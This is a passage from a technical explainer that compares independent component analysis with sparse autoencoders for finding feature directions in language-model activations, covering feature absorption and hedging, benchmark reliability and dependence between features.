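where ωᵢ(t) is the new variance of feature i, and wᵢwᵢᵀ is the d × d table of products of the entries of wᵢ. Different choices of t give different combinations of the same n tables. With enough of them, the algorithm knows the whole space of matrices that these tables span.

The algorithm then looks for the original tables within this space. To find one, it considers the matrices in the space that have no negative eigenvalues and whose diagonal entries sum to 1, and picks the one that best matches a randomly chosen matrix. If this succeeds, the result is wᵢwᵢᵀ for a single feature, which gives the direction up to its sign. Repeating this with other random matrices yields other directions. The algorithm groups similar results, then excludes the directions it has found and searches for the rest.

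This works only if the space contains no other matrices that the search could return. The three features at 120° don't meet this condition, because their tables span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so every direction in the plane qualifies. OverICA fails on them, although a search for the highest skewness succeeds. For random directions, Podosinnikova and colleagues prove that their method finds a true direction with high probability if n is less than about 2d log d, and conjecture that it works up to d²/4. For d = 1,000, these bounds are about 13,800 and 250,000 features, though the proof holds only as d goes to infinity and assumes the space is known exactly.

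The experiments with OverICA were much smaller. With ten dimensions and exact knowledge of the space, OverICA did as well as or better than an older algorithm, FOOBI, up to about 25 sources, the conjectured limit. It did slightly better than its competitors in a test with limited data (15 dimensions, 30 sources and up to 210,000 samples), but these sources had uniform distributions, very unlike those of rarely active features. On 6.76 million image patches with 49 pixels each, it estimated 150 directions in about two hours on a laptop. Many concentrated on small areas of the patch, which is plausible, but nobody knows the true components of such images.

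A larger attempt could fit in memory. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, OverICA needs at least 10,000 matrices with a million entries each, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A full table of fourth cumulants, which several older methods use, would take up 4 terabytes.

The assumption of independence is a bigger concern. If two features tend to occur together, as French text and French names do, C(t) also contains products of their two directions, w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ, which lie outside the space the algorithm is trying to estimate. A few weak dependencies might do little harm, but Podosinnikova and colleagues did not test this. They also leave estimating the strengths to other methods.

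*Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000), by Michael Lewicki and Terrence Sejnowski, takes a different approach. Podosinnikova and colleagues describe it as the first algorithm for overcomplete ICA. It assumes a distribution for the strengths in advance, which makes some explanations of an activation more probable than others. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. If the data also contains a little Gaussian noise, the most probable strengths are those that minimize

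‖x − Ws‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |sₙ|),

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers small strengths. This is the standard objective of sparse coding, and fitting W along with the strengths gives the directions too.

If only the first of the three features at 120° is active, with strength 1, then the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) both reproduce the activation exactly. Their absolute values add up to 1 and 2, so for small λ the method correctly selects the first solution. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the method selects (0, 0, −1) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0). Requiring strengths to be nonnegative fixes this error. The only remaining error occurs when all three features are active and the method finds none. If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, this happens on one input in 8,000.

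Sparsity therefore provides the information about strengths that independence alone cannot. For this reason, *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) recommends sparse coding for activations in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts Lewicki and Sejnowski's work among the direct predecessors of the sparse autoencoder.

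## How are sparse autoencoders related to independent component analysis?

Sparse coding can estimate the strengths of features in superposition, but it has to solve a separate minimization for every activation. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) describes the amount of computation this requires as a practical problem. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the problem by training a small network to produce the strengths in a single pass. ICA and SAEs are both based on a model in which features vary independently, although the two methods look quite different.

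### The SAE objective

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z of n numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation:

z = ReLU(V(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Wz + c.

The number of entries n is usually much larger than the dimension d. Each column of W is an estimated feature direction, and the matching row of V is the vector that reads the feature's strength. Training adjusts V, W and the offsets b and c to minimize the average of

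‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which are never negative here. The columns of W need a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving z and doubling W. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

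### The penalty as an assumption of independence

As in sparse coding, the L1 penalty corresponds to a prior in which the strengths are independent and heavy-tailed. Each strength has the density ν exp(−νzᵢ) for zᵢ ≥ 0, which is the positive half of a Laplace distribution, rescaled to integrate to 1. The joint density is the product of these densities, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per strength. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate, the most probable z minimizes the SAE objective with λ = 2σ²ν. The L1 penalty has no term that contains two strengths, so it cannot represent a prior in which French text and French names tend to occur together.

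*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) works out the corresponding priors for several types of SAE. For a TopK SAE, the prior makes every set of k entries equally likely to be active, so the entries are very nearly independent. With k = 25 and n = 8,192, learning that one entry is active lowers the probability that any other is active from 0.00305 to 0.00293.

When W is square and invertible and there is no noise, the only possible code is z = W⁻¹x. If the strengths can take either sign and have a Laplace distribution, the negative log-likelihood of an activation is, up to a constant,

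ν(|r₁·x| + … + |r_d·x|) − log |det W⁻¹|,

where rᵢ is row i of W⁻¹. Minimizing its average over the data is maximum-likelihood ICA, and the usual version of InfoMax does the same with a smoother heavy-tailed distribution. The determinant stops the read-outs from shrinking to zero, which sparse coding prevents by fixing the lengths of the columns. If the data is whitened and W is restricted to rotations, the determinant is always 1 and the columns already have length 1. ICA and sparse coding then minimize exactly the same quantity, the average of |r₁·x| + … + |r_d·x|.

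An L1 penalty favors independent features only for some distributions. For the two fair coins, the absolute values of the true strengths always add up to 2, but those of the mixtures y₁ and y₂ add up to √2, because one of the two is always zero. The penalty is therefore lower for the mixtures, even though they are dependent. For two independent on/off features that are each active 5% of the time, the penalty is lower for the true directions, averaging 0.100 compared with 0.138 after a 45° rotation.

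### Replacing orthogonality with reconstruction

Standard ICA stops at d directions because it requires the rows of its read-out matrix V to be perpendicular. In 2011, Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, removed this limit. Ordinary ICA on whitened data minimizes the average of g(v₁·x) + … + g(vₙ·x) subject to VVᵀ = I, where g is a smooth version of the absolute value such as log cosh. Their method, reconstruction ICA (RICA), drops the constraint and minimizes the average of

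λ‖VᵀVx − x‖² + g(v₁·x) + … + g(vₙ·x).

The new term is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder that encodes with V and decodes with Vᵀ. For whitened data, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix, so the average error is ‖VᵀV − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of VᵀV − I. This differs from ‖VVᵀ − I‖² only by the constant d − n. If n is at most d, a very large λ therefore forces the rows of V to be perpendicular and have length 1, and RICA becomes ordinary ICA.

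If n is greater than d, the rows cannot all be perpendicular, but reconstruction can still be perfect. For example, multiplying the three feature directions at 0°, 120° and 240° by √(2/3) gives the rows of a matrix V with VᵀV = I, so three read-outs reproduce every activation in the plane. In a test on small image patches, RICA took an hour to learn six times as many directions as there were dimensions, while an earlier method for overcomplete ICA took two days. RICA also worked on data that was only roughly whitened, on which standard ICA gave very noisy results.

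RICA is nearly an SAE. Le and colleagues show that RICA has the same objective as an autoencoder with a linear encoder, tied weights (the decoder is the transpose of the encoder), no offsets and the same penalty. Adding a ReLU and offsets, and usually letting the encoder and decoder weights differ, gives a modern SAE.

The ReLU makes a large difference when features are in superposition. If only the first of the three features is active, with strength 1, RICA's read-outs are about 0.82, −0.41 and −0.41, so all three respond to one feature. A ReLU sets the last two to zero. The offsets help when interference is positive. In the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, an offset of −0.5 acts as the threshold that removes nearly all of the interference, which no linear read-out can do.

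In exchange, an SAE gives up ICA's exact inverse. ICA with d components reconstructs the activation exactly, while the standard SAEs that Lubana and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B explained 69% to 79% of the variance on web text. An SAE's training loss also has no term that compares one entry with another, so the entries may be strongly dependent.

SAEs can have an advantage with correlated features, which FastICA has to reject. The L1 penalty is the same whether two features fire together or on separate inputs, so an SAE can represent "French text" and "French name" with separate entries despite their correlation of 0.47. The independence prior causes problems mainly when another set of directions gives a lower penalty or a smaller error.

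### When does an SAE provably find the true features?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyze the favorable case of independent features that all have the same distribution. They simplify the SAE by tying its weights and leaving out the offsets and the L1 penalty. Even with the correct directions, this SAE can get the strengths wrong. When the three directions are 120° apart and the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it computes strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this error is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. Nonnegative sparse coding would return those values, so the rest of the error comes from encoding in a single pass.

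The problem disappears when features are so rare that almost every input with an active feature has only one. Cui and colleagues prove that the correct directions are then optimal and recover the strengths, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. They also prove that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many entries as features.

At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the condition on dot products. The condition excludes the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' toy network, where neighboring directions are 72° apart. Uniqueness also seems to require a limit on the number of active entries. Four features at right angles in a plane satisfy the other conditions, but a ReLU encoder with all four directions turned by 45° still reconstructs every activation perfectly. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to errors in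 coordinates that mix many features, and report that this makes the learned entries easier to interpret.

Training an SAE may never reach the optimal solution. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a training algorithm that provably recovers all the feature directions under certain conditions, if activations are sparse, nonnegative combinations of features. This holds even when there are more features than dimensions. The algorithm adjusts each entry's offset so that the entry fires sometimes, but not too often. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a refined version balanced reconstruction and sparsity as well as the best alternatives did. It also found more consistent features across training runs than TopK SAEs, whose results depend heavily on the random starting point. The proof applies only to data that fit the assumed model,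 and it is unclear how closely real activations do.

### Nested features and absorption

An SAE can also reconstruct activations perfectly and still learn the wrong features. This happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with four perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions, one active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rare features, B, fire only when the common feature, A, was also active. In what they call *feature absorption*, the SAE now learned one entry that fired for A without B, and another whose direction was the sum of A's and B's.

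The L1 penalty causes this result. When A and B are both active, two separate entries of strength 1 add 2 to the penalty, while a single entry along their combined direction adds only √2. The combined direction would badly reconstruct inputs that contain B without A, but here B never occurs without A.

Absorption also makes the entries more independent, as a calculation with the frequencies from this experiment shows.

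| | True features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Average L1 penalty for A and B | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.40 | −0.11 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.106 | 0.017 |

The absorbed description is also a linear change of coordinates. If the strengths of A and B are s₁ and s₂, and their directions are w₁ and w₂, then

s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ = (s₁ − s₂)w₁ + s₂(w₁ + w₂).

Absorption would therefore also score better than the true features under a version of ICA that minimized mutual information without requiring uncorrelated read-outs. Replacing the L1 penalty with a direct measure of independence would not prevent absorption.

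In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE entry that seemed to represent "starts with S" but did not fire on "short". An entry for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S" (cosine 0.12), but it fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" entry usually does. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. This effect almost vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry's direction, so the model was using the absorbed component.

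*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to fix absorption, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats this conclusion.

### Too few entries and hedging

Absorption requires an SAE with enough entries for both features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with too few. They trained an SAE with a single entry on two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the entry learned one of them correctly. When the second feature fired only alongside the first, in 20% of cases, the entry mixed in some of the second, at about a quarter of the first's weight. They call this mixing *feature hedging*.

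Here the reconstruction error causes the hedging. Without offsets, the best single direction for reconstruction is the one along which the activations have the largest average square, much as in principal component analysis. For these two features, that direction gives the second feature 0.24 times the weight of the first, close to the observed quarter. Its error is 24% lower than that of the correct direction. If the features tend to exclude each other, the entry includes a negative amount of the second. A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging for weakly correlated features, but not for nested features or ones that tend to exclude each other. Giving the SAE a second entry fixed the problem for correlated features, but it leads to absorption for nested ones.

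To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 entries to each, and continued training on another 250 million. If the old entries had absorbed parts of missing features, their directions should change when new entries take over those features. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond the movement expected along random directions. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tested.

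A wider SAE has less hedging, but its extra entries also make it easier for the L1 penalty to produce combined features. In the earlier example, French text and French names each appear in 5% of passages, and both appear in 2.5%. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the average penalty is 0.100 with a separate entry for each. Adding a third entry for "French text with a French name" lowers it to 0.085 without making reconstruction worse. The SAE then has an entry for a combination that the network may never treat as a separate feature.

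One proposed fix for absorption is the matryoshka SAE, which contains a series of smaller SAEs that each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. A small SAE has too few entries to include one for "short", so its "starts with S" entry has to fire on that word too. But small SAEs are also the most prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller SAEs less weight in training, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one common feature and three nested ones, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect results.

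They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 entries, and gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better on several benchmarks than both standard SAEs and matryoshka SAEs with equal weights, although higher weights for the smaller levels worked better on one benchmark. The method reduces absorption and hedging but doesn't remove either, because no single weight can balance the two errors for every feature.

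### Independence across time

An SAE also treats each token as a separate sample. Its loss is a sum over tokens, so the corresponding prior is a product over tokens, which, as Lubana and colleagues point out, assumes independence across time. In real text, however, they found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance at the current one. By chance, 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of the variance of unstructured data in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The activations also occupied more dimensions as a text went on, while a TopK SAE allows the same number of active entries at every token.

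Shuffling all the tokens would leave an SAE's loss unchanged, so the SAE cannot use their order as evidence. It can still learn a feature that stays active for hundreds of tokens, but the penalty for 500 active tokens is the same whether they are consecutive or scattered, and nothing in training favors slow features over fast ones.

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which does use the order of the tokens. It predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and encodes the rest with an SAE, so the prior of independence across time applies only to the new information at each token. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as the best standard SAE.

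However, the two methods represent different information. The researchers split the activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and compared them with the learned codes using centered kernel alignment (CKA), another name for normalized HSIC.

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
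| Temporal Feature Analysis, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predicted part also grouped a story's tokens by event, which standard SAEs did not. But it has no sparsity constraint and typically uses many entries at once, so it does not provide a short list of features to interpret. The method works best in the middle layers. At a layer about 80% of the way through a Llama model, the predicted part no longer dominated the reconstruction, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit such late layers better.

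## What do ICA and sparse autoencoders find in the same language model?

ICA and SAEs make similar assumptions but fail in different ways, so only measurements on real models can show which finds better directions. ICA returns at most d directions and forces their read-outs to be uncorrelated. An SAE can return many more but tends to merge features that occur together. SAEs did better in a 2023 comparison on small language models, but the gap was much smaller in a 2026 study that adapted ICA to activations.

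### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared SAEs with ICA, principal component analysis, individual neurons and random directions. They worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries.

They scored each direction by *automated interpretability*. GPT-4 reads five text fragments where the read-out is high, along with its value at each token, and writes a description of what the direction responds to. GPT-3.5 then predicts the values on ten other fragments from this description, five with high values and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The first five entries of one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so even SAE entries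 often had poor descriptions.

With 150 directions per method, the SAE scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but its lead shrank in later ones. ICA, the best alternative, was about level with the SAE in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. This SAE had twice as many entries as dimensions, but SAEs with half as many entries as dimensions were about as interpretable, so the advantage did not come from having more directions.

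ICA may have done worse than it could have. It converged so slowly that Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million activations, while their SAEs typically used between 5 and 50 million. According to Liu and Han, Cunningham and colleagues used the general-purpose machine-learning library scikit-learn's unmodified FastICA, which often fails to converge on language-model activations.

The comparison also gave some support to the idea behind ICA. SAE entries with heavier-tailed values tended to have higher interpretability scores, although the correlation was weak (the paper gives it as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another). Cunningham and colleagues explain that the combined interference from many other features is roughly Gaussian, so a real feature stands out by its heavy tails. The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

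### Getting FastICA to converge

In June 2026, Liu and Han published a version of FastICA adapted to language models. They applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million residual-stream activations per layer from varied text. SAEs are usually trained on much more data; the public ones for Gemma 2 each used between 4 and 16 billion tokens.

Two changes made FastICA converge more often. The first was to divide every activation by its length before centering and whitening, because a few tokens have extremely large activations that can dominate the fit. The second was a looser stopping rule. FastICA normally stops when every component's vector has almost stopped changing direction between steps, so a single unstable component can make a whole layer fail. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. The table shows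 how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

| Activations | All components must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by length | 8 | 10 |

When a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer than d.

Dividing by length can make independent features dependent, which is a problem for a method based on independence. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when active. If only one is active, its strength is still 1 after the division, but if both are active, each falls to 0.71. The effect should be smaller when many features are active at once, because the length then varies less.

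Convergence also does not show that the components are real features. With only 1,000 activations, 9 of the 12 normalized layers passed the strict rule, more than with a million. But 1,000 is barely more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so many of these components could be false peaks that point at a single input. With a million activations, a typical false peak has an excess kurtosis of about 0.6, compared with a median of about 24 in a random sample of 50 GPT-2 components.

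### Can people interpret the components?

Liu and Han drew 50 stable components at random from each model. Because the sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, its positive and negative values can represent different things, so annotators labeled only the side with the strongest response. They proposed a label from the text with the highest scores, then wrote some new sentences that should activate the component and some that should not.

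| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. Of these, 54 responded mainly to particular words, such as "after". One component in GPT-2's first layer scored −22.4 on "after" in a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. Others responded to broader patterns in the text. A component for video-game language scored 21.5 on advice not to fight "before dragon", and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about not leaving before dinner. In Gemma, one component responded when the text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

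A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences. This expert fully supported 121, partly supported the other six, and often suggested more precise wording. For example, the expert suggested narrowing "scientific research, citation" to the period at the end of a title in a reference list.

These results are good evidence that most ICA components respond strongly to something a person can recognize. The annotators did not label any SAE entries or random directions for comparison, so the results do not show that ICA components are easier to interpret than SAE entries. The second expert also knew the first label, which makes agreement more likely. A label that fits a component's highest scores may not explain the rest, and there are many others to explain because an ICA component has some value on every token, whereas an SAE entry is usually exactly zero.

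ICA has few directions, so it often represents a specific meaning as a mixture of general components. Liu and Han traced the word "bank" through GPT-2 in a paragraph that used it for both a financial institution and a river's edge. The word starts with the same embedding each time. In later layers, the strongest components for the first financial use included "financial" and "investment". For "the grassy bank", they included "water", "crouch, sit" and "area, field", with no single component for riverbanks. An SAE with tens of thousands of entries can include a separate one for riverbanks, whether or not the model has a distinct riverbank feature.

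### Heavy tails and short contexts

In all three models, random directions had nearly Gaussian read-outs, SAE directions had heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. The result for random directions is expected if each activation mixes many features. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs are not explicitly trained to find non-Gaussian directions. ICA's lead over SAEs is less informative because FastICA optimizes for non-Gaussianity. The comparison also favored ICA by using its vectors for reading a component but the SAE's decoder vectors, which pick up more interference and so give more Gaussian read-outs.

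Components with heavy tails often depend on very little text. To measure this, Liu and Han took about 20 strong examples of each component and gave the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, up to 11. They recorded how many tokens it took for the component to be among the 15 strongest again, with the same sign. Components with higher excess kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Components in early layers mostly depended on the current token alone, and those that needed the most context were often in the middle layers.

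The component for "after", which depends on only one token, has an excess kurtosis of 298. An on/off feature active on one token in 300 would have about the same value. Liu and Han suggest that heavy-tailed directions score better on automated interpretability because a person or a language model can easily describe a direction that responds to a single word. If so, choosing directions by kurtosis favors features that are easy to describe, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter most in the model.

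Part of the correlation may come from how they measured context. A component that peaks at a score of 22 can probably lose half of it and still rank among the top 15, whereas one that peaks at 8 may drop out. Heavy-tailed components would then seem to need less context even if shortening the text weakened all components equally. Requiring each component to recover a fixed share of its original score would avoid this problem.

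None of these measurements tests whether the components are independent. In layer 6 of GPT-2, the "financial" component and a currency component were both among the five strongest on the first "bank". A single word is weak evidence, but components with such closely related meanings are unlikely to be fully independent.

### ICA on word embeddings

ICA had found interpretable directions in word embeddings before anyone adapted it to the residual stream. Liu and Han cite work by Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) and by Musil and Mareček (2024). Word embeddings are a simpler case because each word has the same vector in every context.

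Liu and Han also applied ICA to the embeddings of their three models. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a strong component for royalty. "Queen" also has components for women and for the letter Q, while "king" has one for the letter K. Researchers usually describe such pairs with a single difference vector, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen". ICA splits that difference into several components, including ones for spelling, that a single vector would combine.

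Statistics on embeddings also count each word or word fragment once, however common it is in real text, so two components can be independent across the vocabulary but not across running text, or vice versa. The samples are also much smaller. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 entries and its embeddings have 2,304 dimensions, so a direction that points at one typical entry has an excess kurtosis of about 21. A high excess kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that a component represents a property shared by several words.

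### Do the two methods find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the most similar direction in a public SAE for the same layer. They measured similarity by the absolute cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the random samples of 50 components, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in every model. The best match in each model had a similarity between 0.68 and 0.75, and the worst between 0.08 and 0.10.

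Some similarity would arise by chance because an SAE has so many directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 16,000 would have a cosine of about 0.09. The typical match is therefore much better than chance, but the worst matches are no better than chance.

The SAE entry closest to the "after" component has a cosine of 0.44 with it, which is an angle of 64°. That is a large difference for two directions that supposedly represent the same feature, but this entry was also the strongest SAE entry on the component's top example. So the two methods can respond to the same thing and still find considerably different directions for it. This matters little for recognizing a feature, but a lot for changing the model by adding the direction to its activations. For the worst match in each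 model, by contrast, the closest SAE entry was inactive on the component's top example.

Different SAEs also find different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point shared only about 30% of their features. A moderate overlap between ICA and one SAE is therefore not strong evidence against either method. A fairer comparison would use several SAEs and several ICA fits, and check whether features overlap less between the two methods than within each one.

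ICA cannot match most of an SAE's directions because in GPT-2 it finds at most 768 components, or one for every 39 of the SAE's roughly 30,000 entries. If most of those entries are real features, ICA misses nearly all of them. It misses fewer if many entries are combinations or fragments of features, as the results on absorption suggest, but nobody knows how many real features there are.

The two methods' activations also vary differently across a sentence. In one example, several ICA components changed gradually over "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while SAE entries mostly peaked on one token or a short span. Part of this difference comes from the SAE's encoder, which sets weak responses to zero. Applying a threshold to the ICA scores would show whether the underlying directions also contribute to it.

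Comparing the methods can help correct labels. A public website describes one Gemma SAE entry as representing affirmation and encouragement. Liu and Han noticed that it was close to an ICA component for stories about women. The SAE entry had a value of 99.5 in a test sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77.0 when they made the person male, and 40.8 in a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. Their label fits these values better than the public one.

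### Benchmark results

Liu and Han also compared the methods on two tests from SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE benchmarks. One test, *sparse probing*, picks the k read-outs whose averages differ most between two groups of texts, such as world news and other news, and trains a linear classifier on those read-outs alone. A high score for small k means that a few directions contain most of the information that distinguishes the two groups. To make the comparison fair, Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative half.

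Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA did about as well as the public SAEs. It beat principal component analysis and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. In one layer of Gemma, it also beat matryoshka SAEs restricted to their smaller levels, so a small dictionary alone does not explain ICA's results. Like ICA, principal component analysis returns at most d directions, so its lower scores suggest that non-Gaussianity is better than variance for finding useful directions.

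The second test, *targeted probe perturbation*, measures whether removing a few directions affects one concept and leaves others alone. The benchmark trains a classifier for each class, then removes the N read-outs most closely associated with one class. The score is high if this damages that class's classifier much more than the others. ICA beat the public SAEs when N was small or medium, but SAEs caught up as N grew and sometimes overtook it. Liu and Han point out that 500 directions are a large share of ICA's small set. In GPT-2, a full fit has 1,536 half-components, so 500 is about a third of them, but only 3% of an SAE with 16,000 entries.

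ICA's advantage for small N would make sense if SAEs split a broad concept among many specific entries. Removing ten entries about particular countries would then leave most of the information about world news in place, while removing one general component might remove much more of it. This explanation is worth pursuing only if the benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

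Chanin tested SAEBench itself and recommends against using targeted probe perturbation. In one check, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart two scores from single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
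| Sparse probing, 1 entry | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 entries | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 entries | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Targeted perturbation, 500 entries | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 entries, a perturbation score would have to nearly double to count as a reliable improvement. Averaging over layers, as Liu and Han did, reduces the noise but doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

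To test that, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. For targeted perturbation, the rank correlation was −0.03 with 10 entries removed, 0.46 with 100 and 0.60 with 500. ICA therefore beats SAEs most clearly in the range where the score is the weakest measure of the directions' quality. On real activations, perturbation scores with 50 or more entries removed fell as SAEs trained for longer, although their reconstructions improved.

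Sparse probing was more reliable. On tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn, its scores correlated with the true quality of the directions at between 0.48 and 0.87, but it still could not reliably rank similar SAEs. ICA and SAEs are very different, so sparse probing would probably have shown a large gap between them if there were one, and the finding that they perform about equally seems fairly solid. However, the audit included only SAEs, so the benchmark could still favor either method in a way the audit did not detect.

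A good score may also be weak evidence that a method has found real features. Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automated interpretability and editing a model's behavior. If that holds generally, a method could match an SAE on these tests without finding real features. The results for principal component analysis are somewhat reassuring for ICA, since they show that not every set of directions does equally well.

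In a later survey, Barez and colleagues say Liu and Han's results challenge the 2023 verdict, but leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or a method with much unused potential. They recommend it for cases where the features are independent. The experiments suggest it could be used more broadly, because ICA found recognizable components without any evidence that the features were independent.

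### Interpretable directions in untrained networks

A direction with a clear meaning may still not reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in new text had activated that entry.

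In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, which kept the network from recognizing repeated words. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the trained version scored higher.

The likely reason is that the words in text are already rare, recognizable items. A random network scrambles their embeddings but still produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so an SAE can find an entry for it. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if the network builds more abstract features.

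This barely changes the 2023 comparison, which tested several methods on the same trained networks. But the SAE's lead was largest in early layers, where many features are single words, so SAEs may have led partly because they are better at picking out words.

The result matters more for the ICA labels. A component for "after" would probably have heavy tails and a clear label even in an untrained network, and about a third of the labeled components were of this kind. Components for video-game language or for one of two alternatives are better evidence of learning because they depend on combinations of words. Liu and Han did not apply ICA to a random network. This test would be easy, since one fit needs only a million activations, and it would show how many of the 142 labels and how much of the kurtosis come from the text alone.

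## Are the features of real networks independent, singly or in groups?

People can name most of the ICA components that Liu and Han found, but that does not show whether the components vary independently. The few direct measurements suggest that single features often depend on each other, because components with related meanings tend to be strong on the same inputs. Whole groups of features could still be independent, for example if the features for the day of the week varied independently of those for the topic. Methods based on this weaker hypothesis look for subspaces of several dimensions instead of single directions.

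### Dependence that ICA leaves behind

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings. For pairs of components u and v, they computed the average of u²v², the quantity that revealed the dependence between the mixed coins. This average is 1 if the components are independent. FastICA had made all 44,850 pairs uncorrelated, but some were still clearly dependent. The average was 1.93 for the components for cooked food and beer, 2.12 for organs and mental disorders, and 2.32 for DNA and chemistry. It was 0.99 for cooked food and a component with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer".

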